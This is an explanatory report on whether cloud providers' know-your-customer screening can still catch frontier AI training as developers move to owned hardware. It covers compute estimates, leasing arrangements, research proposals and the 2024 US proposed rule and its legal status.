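# Cloud customer screening when frontier AI training moves off hyperscale clouds

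## How does a developer get the computing power to train a frontier model?

Training a large AI model takes more computing power than most companies own, so many developers rent it from cloud companies, which run data centers and sell the use of their machines over a network. Some governments have therefore proposed that cloud companies identify their customers and report those who train very large models. This kind of screening comes from banking, where it is usually called "know your customer", or KYC. In AI, it targets frontier training, which means training a model at or near the largest scale of computing in use at the time. However, some developers may buy their own machines for frontier training, and they may then have no cloud company to screen them.

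### Training runs and how to measure them

A language model is a very large set of adjustable numbers, called parameters. In a training run, software feeds the model batches of data, measures the error in its predictions, and adjusts each parameter slightly in the direction that would have reduced that error. It repeats this step many times. The first stage, pre-training, uses a vast general dataset. Developers then refine the model on smaller datasets or by reinforcement learning, which strengthens behavior that scores well on set tasks. Running the finished model for users is called inference and often happens on the same machines as training.

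Nearly all of the work of training a model is multiplication and addition over big tables of numbers. Accelerators are chips built to do many of these calculations at once. The most common are graphics processing units (GPUs), mainly from the American company Nvidia. *Governing Through the Cloud* (Heim, Fist and colleagues, 2024), a study of what cloud companies could do for AI regulators, describes the larger units that these chips are grouped into. A node is a single computer, which may hold several accelerators. A cluster is a group of linked nodes that can work on one task, and a data center is the facility that houses clusters and supplies what they need to run.

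The size of a run is a count of operations. One FLOP is one arithmetic operation on numbers with a decimal point, and the total for a run follows from the hardware:

training FLOP ≈ number of accelerators × peak FLOP per second of each × share of that peak achieved × seconds of running

Nvidia's H100 is an older chip that the industry still uses as a unit for measuring computing power. Its peak is roughly 10¹⁵ FLOP per second in the number format common in training. A large run can reasonably be assumed to reach 40% of peak, since chips lose time waiting for data and for each other. At that rate, 100,000 H100s running for 100 days would perform about 3.5 × 10²⁶ FLOP. The total can also be calculated from the size of the model and its training data. Training a standard language model takes about six FLOP per parameter for each token (a word or piece of a word) in the data, so a model with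 one trillion parameters and 58 trillion tokens of data also needs about 3.5 × 10²⁶ FLOP. Epoch AI, a nonprofit research institute with a public database of such estimates, uses either method where developers have disclosed the inputs. Where they have not, it infers the figure from the model's benchmark scores, which is much less precise.

Epoch AI estimated that the largest known training run in its database, for the model Grok 4, used approximately 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP. It also found that the computing used to train frontier language models had grown about fivefold a year since 2020, so a fixed compute threshold identifies frontier models only temporarily. Epoch AI projects that tens to hundreds of models will have passed 10²⁶ FLOP by 2030.

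At 40% of its peak speed, one H100 would need about 40,000 years to do the work of that Grok 4 run. A developer can shorten this only by adding chips. The run cannot last too long, because hardware and training methods keep improving, and a rival who starts later with better equipment would eventually finish first. Epoch AI estimates that the limit is around nine months and that frontier runs, whose duration has grown about 1.4-fold a year, will reach it in about 2027, with a wide uncertainty range of 2025 to 2029. After that, growth in training compute has to come from larger clusters or from several clusters working on one run.

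The chips also need fast links. In the usual method, each group of chips processes part of a batch of training data, and the groups must combine their results before the next step can begin, so a slow connection leaves hardware idle. In 2024, Heim and colleagues wrote that large training runs required chips in one physical place. That requirement has since loosened somewhat. Epoch AI now lists spreading a run over more clusters as an option for developers, but developers still use very large single sites. According to Axios' *"Welcome to the AGI era," OpenAI says as GPT-6 Astra debuts* (2026), OpenAI used more than 100,000 GPUs at one site in Texas for its largest run to date.

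Such a site needs a large power supply as well as chips. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026) puts OpenAI's whole fleet at the end of 2025 at 1.9 gigawatts, with the computing capacity of about 1.7 million H100s. That is a little over a kilowatt per H100 equivalent, including cooling and other overheads. A cluster of 100,000 H100s would therefore draw a little over 100 megawatts, about as much as 80,000 average American homes.

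Only part of a fleet like that trains new models at any time. Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI split its 2025 computing about evenly between inference and R&D, and that in 2024 most of the R&D share went to experiments rather than final training runs. A customer with an enormous cluster may therefore be doing no frontier training. But the cluster's size does limit how large a single run can be, since the run cannot use more computation than all the machines could perform in that time.

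### Six arrangements, from renting to owning

A developer needs a building, accelerators and electric power, and can rent or own each of them. INCOMPAS, a US trade association for internet and communications networks, told the government in 2024 that renting space takes less capital at the start, while building lets a company have the facility it wants. Several arrangements combine renting and owning. The table orders them by how much the AI developer controls. Its entries on power and visibility describe usual practice, and individual contracts differ.

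| Arrangement | Owner of the building | Owner of the accelerators | Holder of the power contract | Who can see what runs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shared hyperscale cloud | Cloud company or its landlord | Cloud company | Cloud company or its landlord | Cloud company sees hardware, hours, power draw, network traffic and often chip activity |
| Dedicated cluster | Cloud company or its landlord | Cloud company | Cloud company or its landlord | Cloud company sees much the same, with less on chip activity if the customer runs all the software |
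| Colocation | Colocation operator | Developer | Operator | Developer; the operator sees power draw |
| Wholesale lease | Landlord | Developer | Usually the landlord, at the tenant's cost | Developer; the landlord sees the load of the hall or building |
| Build-to-suit lease | Landlord | Developer | Landlord or developer | Developer; the landlord knows the design capacity |
| Owned facility | Developer | Developer | Developer, unless it generates its own power | Developer; the utility, if there is one, sees the load |

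A developer can rent machines in a shared hyperscale cloud, run by one of the few companies that operate general-purpose clouds at the largest scale, such as Amazon, Microsoft or Google. These hyperscalers divide their hardware among many customers and reassign it as demand shifts, which suits experiments and smaller models. For a frontier run, the developer will normally want a dedicated cluster, a block of machines that serves it alone for months or years. Hyperscalers offer these, and so do specialized AI clouds, or neoclouds, smaller companies whose main business is renting out accelerators. Shared clouds and dedicated clusters are both forms of infrastructure as a service (IaaS), the rental of processing, storage or networks on which the customer runs software it chooses.

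A cloud company learns a fair amount about a rented cluster without looking at the customer's code or data. Heim and colleagues found, partly from interviews with six providers, that billing records already contain the type and number of chips and the hours of use, and that routine maintenance produces figures on power draw and traffic between nodes. A frontier training run is recognizable in these data because it keeps tens of thousands of accelerators in steady use, with characteristic patterns of communication among them and little traffic to the outside internet. In "bare metal" rentals, where the customer is responsible for all the software on the machines, the provider has trouble measuring how busy the chips are, but it still controls the network and knows what it has rented out and for how long.

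A developer can also buy its own servers and place them in someone else's data center, an arrangement called colocation. The data center's operator supplies space, power, cooling and connections. (INCOMPAS uses the word more broadly and includes rented equipment.) The operator meters electricity and controls who enters the building, but it has no reason to know how many FLOP the servers perform and runs no software on them that would measure this.

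Under a wholesale lease, the developer rents a whole hall or building and fills it with its own servers. Under a build-to-suit lease, a property company builds the data center for one named tenant, who signs for years and has a say in the design from the start. The landlord knows who the tenant is and how many megawatts the site can take, which in a build-to-suit project strongly suggests what the tenant plans to do. But a hall full of accelerators also draws a lot of power for inference, so a landlord who can see only the power meter would struggle to distinguish it from training.

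When a developer owns the whole facility, including the land, only its staff can directly observe a training run. A utility or local permit office may still know that the site exists.

Real projects often combine these arrangements. A specialized AI cloud can lease a building wholesale, install its own accelerators, and rent them to a developer as a dedicated cluster. The landlord then deals with the cloud company and may never deal with the developer. The accelerators may also belong to another company in the developer's corporate group. Epoch AI estimates who owns AI chips separately from who uses them, since some leading developers rent nearly all of their computing while others belong to a parent company that owns a huge fleet of chips. For customer screening, the relationship between the developer and the owner of the accelerators matters most. In the first two arrangements, the owner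 sells computing to the developer, which is a separate company. In the other four, a developer that owns its accelerators has no such seller.

### Customer screening and its model in banking

Banks screen customers because criminals need accounts. The law makes banks intermediaries, meaning third parties that provide a service an activity needs and have a duty to check or report that activity. A bank must identify each customer by asking for a name, an address and, for a company, the people who ultimately own or control it. It must also verify the answers against documents or other independent sources, keep records of the customer and the transactions so that investigators can reconstruct them later, and report suspicious dealings to the authorities. Banks check riskier customers more closely, and may commission intelligence reports on a company's owners.

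*Oversight for Frontier AI through a Know-Your-Customer Scheme for Compute Providers* (Egan and Heim, 2023) proposed extending this to the companies that rent out computing for AI. The provider would identify and verify any customer who seeks computing above a threshold, keep records of use, and report customers who match a high-risk profile set by the government. The threshold would be a number of operations, which providers can work out from the chip-hours on their invoices. The 100-day run on 100,000 H100s, for example, comes to 240 million chip-hours. The provider can convert that to FLOP with the formula above by assuming a utilization rate, or get an upper bound by assuming the chips ran at peak performance throughout.

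Screening customers is in some respects easier for a cloud provider than for a bank. Very few customers need a frontier-scale cluster, so a provider can examine each of them properly. It usually has time to do so. *Data Center Outsourcing* (2026), by the law firm WilmerHale, notes that customers in these deals typically buy a future service from a site that may still lack permits, power or a finished building. The provider therefore learns who its customer is long before training begins.

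A developer could try to evade screening by spreading a training run over several clouds, much as money launderers break one large transaction into several small ones to stay under a reporting threshold, a practice called structuring. Heim and colleagues consider this hard at the frontier. If the next generation of models takes about ten times the computing power of the last, a developer trying to stay under a threshold set just above current models would need more than ten providers, each with a very large cluster available. Even then, every provider would have a record of its own share, and a regulator could in principle combine those records.

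A developer that trains on its own accelerators leaves no such records with anyone. Egan and Heim suggested that large technology companies might have to monitor and document their internal use as a cloud company would. Heim and colleagues also wanted in-house computing covered, but conceded that there is no independent check when the developer and the provider are in effect the same entity, and that regulators may need whistleblower schemes or direct inspections instead. These measures would place duties on the owner of the machines, whereas customer screening in its original form places them on the seller of a service and reveals nothing when there is no seller. How much frontier training would screening still catch if owning the machines, or leasing a building to put them in, became cheaper than renting them from a cloud?

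## Why was the cloud chosen as the place to screen customers?

The US government first wanted cloud companies to identify their customers because of hackers. AI researchers took up the idea almost three years later for a different purpose. Both groups turned to cloud companies because a company that rents out machines knows things about its customers that investigators struggle to find out any other way.

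### Hackers on rented servers

On 19 January 2021, his last full day in office, President Donald Trump signed *Executive Order 13984* (Federal Register, 2021). The order targeted foreign hackers who rent servers from American companies to attack American targets. By the time investigators obtain a server's records through legal process, the hackers may have moved to another server and destroyed the evidence. Foreign resellers, who buy capacity from an American provider and rent it out, make the hackers even harder to trace. In a statement the same day, O'Brien (2021), Trump's national security adviser, wrote, without giving figures, that abuse of rented US infrastructure had played a role in every cyber incident of the previous four years, including the intrusions at the security firm FireEye and the software maker SolarWinds.

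Trump ordered the Commerce Department to propose rules requiring cloud providers to verify the identity of every foreign customer. Providers would record the customer's name, address, national identification number, contact details and source of payment, and the IP address and time of each login. The department could also restrict or ban accounts held by particular foreigners or customers in particular countries.

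The order sets no minimum account size and covers even free trial accounts, because a hacker may need only one cheap server. It does not mention AI, but its definition of IaaS includes whole machines rented to a single customer, which is how a developer rents a dedicated cluster. It does not apply to American customers because its legal basis is a statute that lets the president control dealings with foreigners during a declared national emergency. According to the Center for Cybersecurity Policy, the Biden administration adjusted the order but chose not to revoke it.

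### From hackers to AI developers

In October 2022 the United States restricted exports of advanced AI chips to China. Chinese companies could still rent the same chips over a network, and Egan and Heim wanted the government to be able to see and limit this. They also wanted it to know who was training the most powerful models, including in the United States. They preferred screening to a ban on cloud access, partly because rented computing is easier to control than exported hardware. *Accessing Controlled AI Chips via Infrastructure as a Service*, also by Heim and Egan, argues the same, since a provider can meter each customer's use and cut off access at any time, whereas nobody can recall a chip after its export.

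Egan and Heim suggested building on Trump's order by having providers make light identity checks on all the customers it covered and thorough ones on those above a compute threshold. President Biden's Executive Order 14110 of October 2023 combined the two purposes by requiring providers to report foreign customers who train very large models. The Commerce Department wrote the 2024 proposed rule to carry out both orders. Trump revoked Biden's order in January 2025.

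The case for the cloud also rested on the cost of owning data centers. Egan and Heim wrote that AI needed so much computing that most developers could not practically build and run their own. Heim and colleagues likewise wrote that developers rented computing because building had a large upfront cost. Egan and Heim also thought the United States would benefit if developers kept renting, since most cloud companies were American and subject to American rules. None of this makes renting technically necessary for frontier training, and if owning became cheap enough, there would be less reason to expect developers to use the cloud.

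### What the provider would do

Under Egan and Heim's scheme, screening begins when a customer places an order. Anyone who wants thousands of accelerators usually has to negotiate with a sales team, so the provider can compare the order with the threshold before supplying anything. If a customer's needs are uncertain, the provider would keep a running count of chip-hours, with warnings at, for example, 50% and 80% of the threshold.

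Suppose the threshold is 10²⁶ FLOP, the figure in Executive Order 14110. At 40% of peak speed, an H100 performs about 1.4 × 10¹⁸ FLOP in an hour, so the threshold equals roughly 69 million H100-hours. A customer using 100,000 H100s would trigger the first warning after about two weeks, trigger the second after 23 days, and reach the threshold on day 29. If the provider had not finished its checks by then, it would have to cut off access.

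For these checks, the provider would collect the customer's proof of incorporation, the names of its directors and board members, and personal details of anyone who owns at least a quarter of it or exercises substantial control over it. The provider would compare the answers with government registries and ask what the computing is for. Later it would watch for changes, such as usage that resembles training from a customer who had planned to run a finished model.

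Egan and Heim suggested several criteria for the high-risk profile that would trigger a report to the government. These include being on the Entity List, the US list of foreign organizations subject to special export restrictions, having money of unclear origin, and requesting far more computing than current leading models need. Reports of such requests could give the government early notice of a jump in capability.

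Heim and colleagues proposed a larger role for providers. A provider would help protect models from theft, keep records of use, verify customers' claims and enforce rules against customers. For example, if a developer claimed to have trained several small models rather than one large one, the provider could check whether the developer's usage matched that claim. It could also refuse to supply a very large run until the developer proved that it had notified the government. Heim and colleagues wanted these checks to cover American developers too, who could also build dangerous models. They acknowledged that this would probably take new legislation, and that the government had no explicit power to make a provider stop a foreign customer's run solely because someone might misuse the model later.

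### What a provider can observe

Heim and colleagues sorted the evidence available to a provider by how far it reaches into the customer's work:

| Evidence | Examples | What it helps to establish | Can the customer distort it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Customer details | Name, billing address, payment card, login times | Who the customer is | Yes, much of it |
| Order and billing | Type and number of chips, hours of use | The most computing the customer could have used | Hardly or not at all |
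| Cluster measurements | Power draw, traffic between nodes | Whether the work looks like training or inference | To some extent, probably at a cost in performance |
| Node measurements | Activity of chip cores, use of memory | How many operations the chips performed | To some extent, probably at a cost in performance |
| Code and data | Model design, training data | Which model the customer is training, and on what | The provider does not normally see it |

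Billing data are the hardest to distort, but they give only an upper limit on the compute used for a training run. Egan and Heim note that experiments and repeated attempts can bring a developer's total use to two to four times that of the final run. A bill for 3.5 × 10²⁶ FLOP could therefore cover a model whose training run used about 0.9 to 1.8 × 10²⁶ FLOP.

The total computing that one provider records can also understate a training run, because a developer could train a model partway with one provider and finish it with another, staying below the threshold at both. Heim and colleagues therefore wanted providers to record computing speed as well as the total, since the size of the cluster would still reveal such a customer. Network traffic into and out of the cluster can also help show whether machines elsewhere took part in the run.

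Software can use such measurements to classify the work. Heim and colleagues cited classifiers that reached 95% accuracy in telling AI workloads apart, but doubted that they would do as well on a commercial cloud, because the researchers behind them had mostly run the workloads themselves, on a narrow range of hardware. Even a 5% error rate might be too high if each mistake could mean reporting an innocent customer to a regulator. Heim and colleagues suggested combining the classifier with the customer's own declaration of its workload, and asking questions when the two disagreed.

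Newer results are more encouraging. Gargiulo and Kulp (2026), in *Workload Identification with Physical Side Channels for AI Governance*, separated training from inference and from non-AI work with 97% accuracy, using only the power draw of one Nvidia H200 and testing on models that were not in their classifier's training data. Kimpson, Baker and Graham (2026), in *Detecting AI Training in Datacentre Power*, simulated the power draw of a data center and detected at least 96% of training runs that the operator did not try to hide, with a false-alarm rate of 1%. Recognizing training reliably now looks more realistic than it did in 2024, though a single chip and a simulation are still some way from a working frontier cluster. Many proposals for governing AI through computing implicitly depend on this ability, according to *Detecting Hidden ML Training With Zero-Overhead Telemetry* (2026). Gargiulo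 and Kulp also note that an outsider can measure power without the operator's cooperation, so this method could in principle work where there is no cloud company.

### Why the scheme looked cheap

Egan and Heim cite an estimate that US financial institutions spent $40.7 billion on customer screening and related duties in 2022, but they expected nothing close to that for AI because so few companies would be involved. They proposed an initial threshold at about the amount of computing used to train GPT-4, OpenAI's leading model at the time, at an estimated cost of $50 million. Only a handful of models would have reached that threshold, and anyone who could pay for such a training run could also afford the screening paperwork.

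Cloud providers were also few and large. Egan and Heim named Microsoft, Google, Amazon, Oracle and Nvidia as companies with the staff to run customer checks. One provider typically serves several AI developers, so a regulator could deal with a short list of providers and let them identify the customers that mattered. In an interview quoted in *On the compute governance era and what has to come after*, Heim estimated that probably fewer than 30 actors worldwide were ordering more than 1,000 chips for a couple of months.

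This argument holds as long as the threshold keeps up with the frontier. Egan and Heim expected growing training runs to bring more customers over a fixed threshold, and wanted the government to review it regularly. But the small number of customers is also a weakness, because if a handful of developers do nearly all frontier training, each one that moves to its own machines takes a large share of that training out of the scheme. When Egan and Heim wrote, the leading independent developers mostly rented their computing. Epoch AI still lists OpenAI and Anthropic as owning little of the computing they use, though both are reportedly interested in investing in their own.

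### Developers that use their own hardware

Egan and Heim tentatively suggested that large technology companies monitor their own use, but did not include this in the basic scheme. They wrote that a broad definition of "compute provider" would leave the scheme "open to the possibility" of covering in-house computing above the threshold, but left the question to further research. They also thought the president would probably have to grant new authority for this. Executive Order 13984 would not have been enough, because an American company training on its own machines is not a foreign customer of a cloud provider.

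Heim and colleagues took a firmer position. They counted even companies such as Meta, which mainly use their computing themselves, as providers, and wrote that a company should not escape the rules by calling its use "internal provisions" or by failing to list itself as a customer. An owner can protect its models and keep records much as a cloud company would, but it cannot check itself independently. The paper's starting point was that governments often depend on AI companies' own reports, which may be unreliable. If an owner keeps the records of its own training, the government is again depending on the company's own reports.

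Besides whistleblower schemes and inspections, Heim and colleagues suggested "prudential" regulation in the longer term, with standing rules like those that keep banks sound. A company that broke them could lose its operating license or its access to advanced chips. The researchers had similar doubts about cloud companies with close financial ties to a customer, such as Microsoft with OpenAI and Amazon with Anthropic. Both sides gain from rapid progress, so they have a motive to collude on false reports. A developer that rents computing power may also lack a fully independent check.

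### What newer research makes of the idea

Supporters of screening now talk more about China than about oversight of AI in general. *Closing the Remote Access Loop* (Issues in Science and Technology, 2026), by a visiting fellow at the Center for a New American Security, a Washington think tank, describes how Shenzhen University used restricted Nvidia chips through Amazon's cloud. This came to light only because Reuters journalists searched Chinese procurement documents. *How Sovereign Is Sovereign Compute?* (Yi, Nie and colleagues, 2025) reviews 775 data center projects outside the United States and concludes that the U.S. government can regulate chips already installed abroad through the data centers' operators.

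Tan (2026) was more cautious in *The Geopolitical Debates Over Controlling Cloud Compute*, arguing that providers would have to do most of the customer vetting and that the added cost could push foreign data centers toward Chinese chips. Tan also questioned the scale of the problem, noting that the Shanghai start-up INF Tech had remote access to about 2,300 of Nvidia's Blackwell chips, enough to refine a frontier model but far too few to train one. If Washington restricted access, he favored strict checks on Entity List companies and their affiliates, with audits for customers above a compute threshold. The 2026 remote access rule has since put some of this access under export controls.

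A general shift from renting chips to owning them may not matter much for keeping Chinese companies away from restricted chips, because export controls already limit what those companies can buy. But an American developer can buy the chips and avoid cloud screening. The argument that screening helps keep restricted chips from China therefore does little to show that it would still catch frontier training in the United States.

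Other researchers have proposed different checks. *Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports* (2026) proposes that cloud providers report each customer's total FLOP twice a year to accredited auditors or the Bureau of Industry and Security, the Commerce Department agency that runs export controls. For this to work, providers would probably have to share information with each other. *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* (2025) goes much further, proposing that only approved customers be allowed to reach frontier scale, as part of a system that could pause AI development.

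*Beyond Training* (2026) extends the provider's role to inference, where screening is harder because providers handle many small, often automated requests instead of long contracts with a few companies. It also reports an argument by a researcher named Alexander that capable open-weight models, which anyone can download and run, have made such controls partly obsolete. That argument applies mainly to the use of finished models, since training a frontier model still takes a very large cluster.

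Lu (2025) warned in *Compute Monitoring* that if the government forced providers to open encrypted customer data, this could conflict with the US Constitution's protections of privacy and free speech. *Comprehensive AI governance requires addressing non-model gains* (2026) questions whether monitoring customers' cloud activity would be legally and commercially workable at the required scale. These objections are weaker against Egan and Heim's original scheme, which relies on identity checks and billing records and does not require access to code or data.

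A shift to machines that developers own is a basic problem for cloud customer screening. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) identifies incompleteness as the main limitation of cloud providers' records, which leave out computing on a developer's own premises.

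## What did the 2024 US proposed rule require, and what became of it?

The 2024 US proposed rule would have required American cloud companies to identify their foreign customers and to tell the Commerce Department when one of those customers trained a very large AI model. Almost three years later, the rule appears dormant, and the order behind its AI provisions is no longer in force.

Trump's order of January 2021 gave the Commerce Department 180 days to propose rules on identifying customers, but the department took three years. According to Chemical Facility Security News, a blog that follows federal security rules, the full proposal went to the White House for review in August 2023, about eleven weeks before Biden signed Executive Order 14110. The official agenda that fall still described only the measures against hackers, so the department must have added the AI provisions during the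 review. Most of them are in one of the proposal's eleven sections, and the rest of the text is largely about hacking.

### Identifying foreign customers

The Bureau of Industry and Security's proposed rule, *Taking Additional Steps To Address the National Emergency* (2024), would require every American IaaS provider to write and follow a "customer identification program". The provider would first establish whether a customer is foreign. US citizens, permanent residents, organizations formed under US law, and anyone located in the country would count as American. If the customer is a company, the provider would also have to check its beneficial owners, the individuals who own or control at least 25% of it or exercise substantial control over it. The rule would not apply to the account if the customer and all its beneficial owners are American.

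A Delaware start-up would therefore come under the rule if a French citizen living in Paris owned 30% of it. If five people in Paris each owned 20%, none of them would reach the 25% threshold, and the provider would have to judge whether any of them had substantial control. The department asked commenters how to define "substantial control".

The provider would collect most of the details listed in Trump's order from a foreign customer or owner, including contact details, source of payment and login records. A company would also name its beneficial owners and the country under whose law it was formed. The department dropped national identification numbers, which the order had listed, after public comments convinced it that checking them would be burdensome and unnecessary.

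The provider would have to verify these details before opening the account. It could use documents, other methods or both, as long as it formed a reasonable belief about who the customer was. It would have to set out in its program when it would refuse an account, restrict one while checks continued, or close one after they failed. It would also have to keep the records for at least two years after the customer closed or last used the account, so that investigators could ask for them.

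Each year the provider would certify to the department that its program was up to date. In the certification, it would also describe the tools it uses to detect hacking and large training runs, state how many customers it has, list its foreign resellers, and explain what it is doing about each foreign account it has not verified. The department could demand a copy of the program within ten days and request an audit. Providers with an approved program for deterring abuse could be exempted from the identification duties, but would still have to report AI training.

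Foreign resellers would need similar programs. The department cannot easily enforce rules against a reseller abroad, so the proposal puts the burden on its American supplier. The supplier would submit the reseller's certifications along with its own, and would have to end the relationship within 30 days if it knew the reseller had failed to fix a problem.

The department could also impose "special measures", which are bans or conditions on accounts. These could apply to a particular foreign person who uses American clouds for hacking, or to everyone in a country where a significant number of people do so. A measure would last up to a year unless the department extended it. Providers would have at least 180 days to comply, which is slow given that hackers can quickly move to another server.

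A company that broke the rule would face a civil penalty of up to $250,000, adjusted for inflation, or twice the value of the transaction, whichever was greater. The second figure could be very large for a contract to supply a frontier-scale cluster. Willful violations could bring a fine of up to $1 million and, for individuals, up to 20 years in prison.

### Reporting large training runs

A provider would have to report any transaction by or for a foreign person that "results or could result" in the training of a large AI model that could help with hacking. The simplest case is a foreign company that contracts to train such a model on the provider's machines. The Bureau of Industry and Security also gives the example of an American company that invests in a foreign developer and pays partly in computing credits. The American company would have to report the deal if it had reason to believe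 that the developer would use the credits to train such a model. If a training run did not meet the technical conditions at first, the provider would have to report it if it later had reason to believe that the model would meet them.

The duty depends on the provider's "knowledge", which US export law defines broadly. The term includes awareness that something is highly probable, and the government can infer that awareness when a company consciously disregards facts or avoids learning them. A provider therefore could not excuse itself by not asking why a customer wanted 50,000 accelerators. It might have a better excuse if the customer split a training run among several providers and each saw only a workload of ordinary size.

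The provider would have to report within 15 days of the transaction or of learning about it. A foreign reseller would have the same 15 days to report to its American supplier, which would have to pass the report to the department within 30 days of the transaction. Because an example in the rule treats a signed agreement as a covered transaction, the first report on a frontier run could reach the department well before training began.

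The report would give the customer's identity, payment details and login records. It would also cover the training run itself:

- the estimated number of operations
- the expected start and completion dates
- training practices, including the type of accelerator
- how the customer protects the model's weights (its trained parameters)
- any security breach in the past four years that exposed the weights or source code of a model

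The provider can estimate the number of operations from its billing records, but it would have to ask the customer for most of the other information. The department estimated that a report would take 20 minutes on average, which seems low because the report includes four years of the customer's security history.

The AI section would not have allowed the department to stop a training run. The department could have asked follow-up questions, which the provider would have had to answer within 15 days, but the run could have gone ahead in the meantime. The special measures required evidence of hacking, so training a large model alone would not have triggered them. The proposal was therefore weaker than the scheme of Heim and colleagues, which would have let a provider hold back a very large run.

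The proposal also left open which models would count. It used the term "dual-use foundation model", which Executive Order 14110 had defined as a broadly trained model with at least tens of billions of parameters that performs well, or could easily be modified to perform well, at tasks that seriously threaten security. But whether a model counted would depend on technical conditions that the department would publish later. These might include a compute threshold, but the proposal gave no number, so companies had to comment on a reporting duty without knowing how many customers it would cover. The department planned to issue the conditions as interpretive rules, which agencies can generally change without a new round of public comment. This would have let it update them quickly as technology advanced.

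### The developers and providers it left out

The rule would not have required a provider to verify or report an American developer, however large its training run, and most of the leading developers are American. OpenAI or Anthropic could have trained every model on rented clusters without triggering a report, unless a foreign beneficial owner or partner brought the account within the rule's scope. Like Trump's order, the rule rested on emergency powers that cover only dealings with foreigners.

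A move to owned hardware would reduce the 2024 proposed rule's reach only if a foreign developer stopped renting from a provider the rule covers. An American developer's move from the cloud to its own data center would make no difference, because the rule would not have applied to that developer anyway.

The Bureau of Industry and Security also does not count an American company's foreign subsidiary as a US provider, though it does count a foreign branch, which is part of the same legal entity. Commenters had argued that covering subsidiaries would exceed Trump's order, and the department accepted this. A foreign developer could therefore rent a cluster in Dublin from an American cloud company's Irish subsidiary, and neither the subsidiary nor its parent would have to report the run if the subsidiary owned the machines and sold the service itself. If the subsidiary were reselling its parent's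 capacity, it would probably count as a foreign reseller, and the rule's duties would apply. So whether a run had to be reported might depend on which company in the group owned the servers, and a large cloud company can arrange that as it likes.

### Objections to the rule

The most basic objection was that screening would not stop hackers. A hacker can use a stolen identity or break into the account of a customer who has already passed. Some commenters told the department in 2021 that hackers were savvy enough to avoid identity checks. In 2023, the President's National Security Telecommunications Advisory Committee, which advises the White House on communications security, found that screening would do little against hackers.

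The department argued that records from the checks would help investigators trace hackers. That is plausible for careless hackers, but less so for the state-backed groups that worried the White House most. This doubt applies much less to frontier training, because nobody can rent tens of thousands of accelerators for months with a stolen credit card. A well-funded front company might still get through, but it would have far more to hide than a hacker with a trial account.

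The dispute over cost was longer. The department estimated that the rule would affect between 25 and 1,837 firms. The lower figure counts a core group of providers operating in the United States, and the upper figure adds all 1,812 telecommunications resellers in the country, although the department thought most of them did not resell cloud services. It put the total cost at between $270,672 and $171.7 million a year, a range too wide to give much idea of the actual cost.

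Much of this range comes from the assumed number of identity checks. The department assumed that each check would take 20 minutes and cost about $39, using a manager's average wage doubled to cover benefits and overhead. Its high estimate for the checks, about $71.5 million a year, is what 1,837 firms would pay if each checked 1,000 new accounts. Its low estimate, $77,880, would cover only about 2,000 checks a year across the industry. That is hard to believe, because the rule includes free trials and the department described the market as dominated by four large providers.

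Critics also thought $39 was far too low, and pointed to banks' costs of $500 to $4,500 per check. At those prices, the 1.8 million checks in the high estimate would cost about $900 million to $8.3 billion a year. Banks are an imperfect comparison, because their checks on a company can involve complicated ownership and a long financial history, while the proposed rule would let a provider use a simpler method for a low-risk customer. But 20 minutes is not much time to identify every beneficial owner of a foreign company and resolve any discrepancies. The true average would probably fall between $39 and the banking figures, depending on how many customers were companies.

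Small firms had particular reason to worry about the rule. i2Coalition told the department in *Comments of Internet Infrastructure Coalition* (2024) that most of its members, which include cloud providers, data centers and web hosts, were small or medium-sized businesses. The department had considered exempting small firms but decided this would leave hackers an easy way in. It offered some relief by allowing resellers to adopt their supplier's identification program, and asked whether small resellers would find it harder to develop their own.

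The cost dispute matters little for frontier training, where even a $4,500 check would be trivial. The expense comes from checking every foreign customer, however small, which the hacking order requires. The department let providers adjust their checks to the risk, but it imposed the same minimum on everyone and did not adopt Egan and Heim's lighter checks for customers below a compute threshold.

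Industry critics also saw a conflict with the Stored Communications Act, a 1986 law that limits when providers may give the government information about their customers. Investigators must generally use a subpoena, court order or warrant. The AI reports would bypass that requirement, because the provider would send a customer's identity, payment details and login records straight to a government department. The identification program mostly avoids this problem, since the records stay with the provider until someone lawfully requests them.

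The Bureau of Industry and Security had written that its data requirements were consistent with national and international obligations, either because the law did not protect the information or because an exemption applied. But this general assurance was a response to earlier comments about European and Californian privacy law, and it does not settle the question under the 1986 act. A provider might be able to solve the problem by getting the customer's consent, which the act accepts as a ground for disclosure. Consent would be fairly easy to include in a negotiated contract for a large cluster. Congress could also write an exception into the law.

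BSA, a trade group for software companies, asked the department to set the trigger for AI reports at 10²⁶ FLOP. Executive Order 14110 had already used this figure in a test that was to apply until the department set its own conditions. That test also required the training run to use a cluster in a single data center, with fast internal links and a peak speed of at least 10²⁰ operations per second, about that of 100,000 H100s.

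Providers can compare a numerical threshold with their billing records, whereas nobody can be sure what a model will be able to do before its training ends. But a number becomes outdated quickly, so the department would have to keep raising it to keep reports rare. The department could have met BSA's request and kept its flexibility by starting with 10²⁶ and reviewing the figure every year.

### After the revocation of Biden's order

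On 20 January 2025, Trump revoked Executive Order 14110 through Executive Order 14148. The proposed rule remained pending, as a proposal does until the agency finalizes or withdraws it. But the revocation removed the instruction to require reports on AI training, along with the temporary 10²⁶ test. It also ended a separate instruction for the department to collect reports directly from companies developing the most powerful models and from anyone who acquired a very large computing cluster. Those reporting duties applied to American companies whether or not they used a cloud provider, so for frontier training in the United States, their loss mattered more than the proposed rule's uncertain future.

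Executive Order 13984, the hacking order, still stands, so the legal basis for identifying foreign customers is intact. Presidents must renew a national emergency every year to keep it in force, and Trump's renewal notices for the emergency over foreign hacking (White House, 2025; Federal Register, 2026) both list the order among the steps taken under it. The 2026 notice, dated 24 March, records the revocation of Executive Order 14110 but no revocation of Executive Order 13984.

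The AI reports have a weaker legal basis. The proposal's formal list of legal authorities includes Executive Order 13984 but not Executive Order 14110, so the department could try to defend the reports under Executive Order 13984. That order gives the department broad power to issue rules for the order's purposes, and the reports cover only models that could help with hacking. But the order never mentions AI, and identifying a customer is different from reporting what the customer trains. A court might well decide that the department had exceeded its authority. Duties on foreign resellers are easier to defend because the order already names resellers as part of the problem.

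A president could restore the missing authority without Congress. The White House's *Letters to the Speaker of the House and President of the Senate* (2023) show that Biden issued his order partly under the same national emergency over hacking, which President Barack Obama declared in 2015. That emergency is still in effect, so a new order could again instruct the department to require reports on foreign customers.

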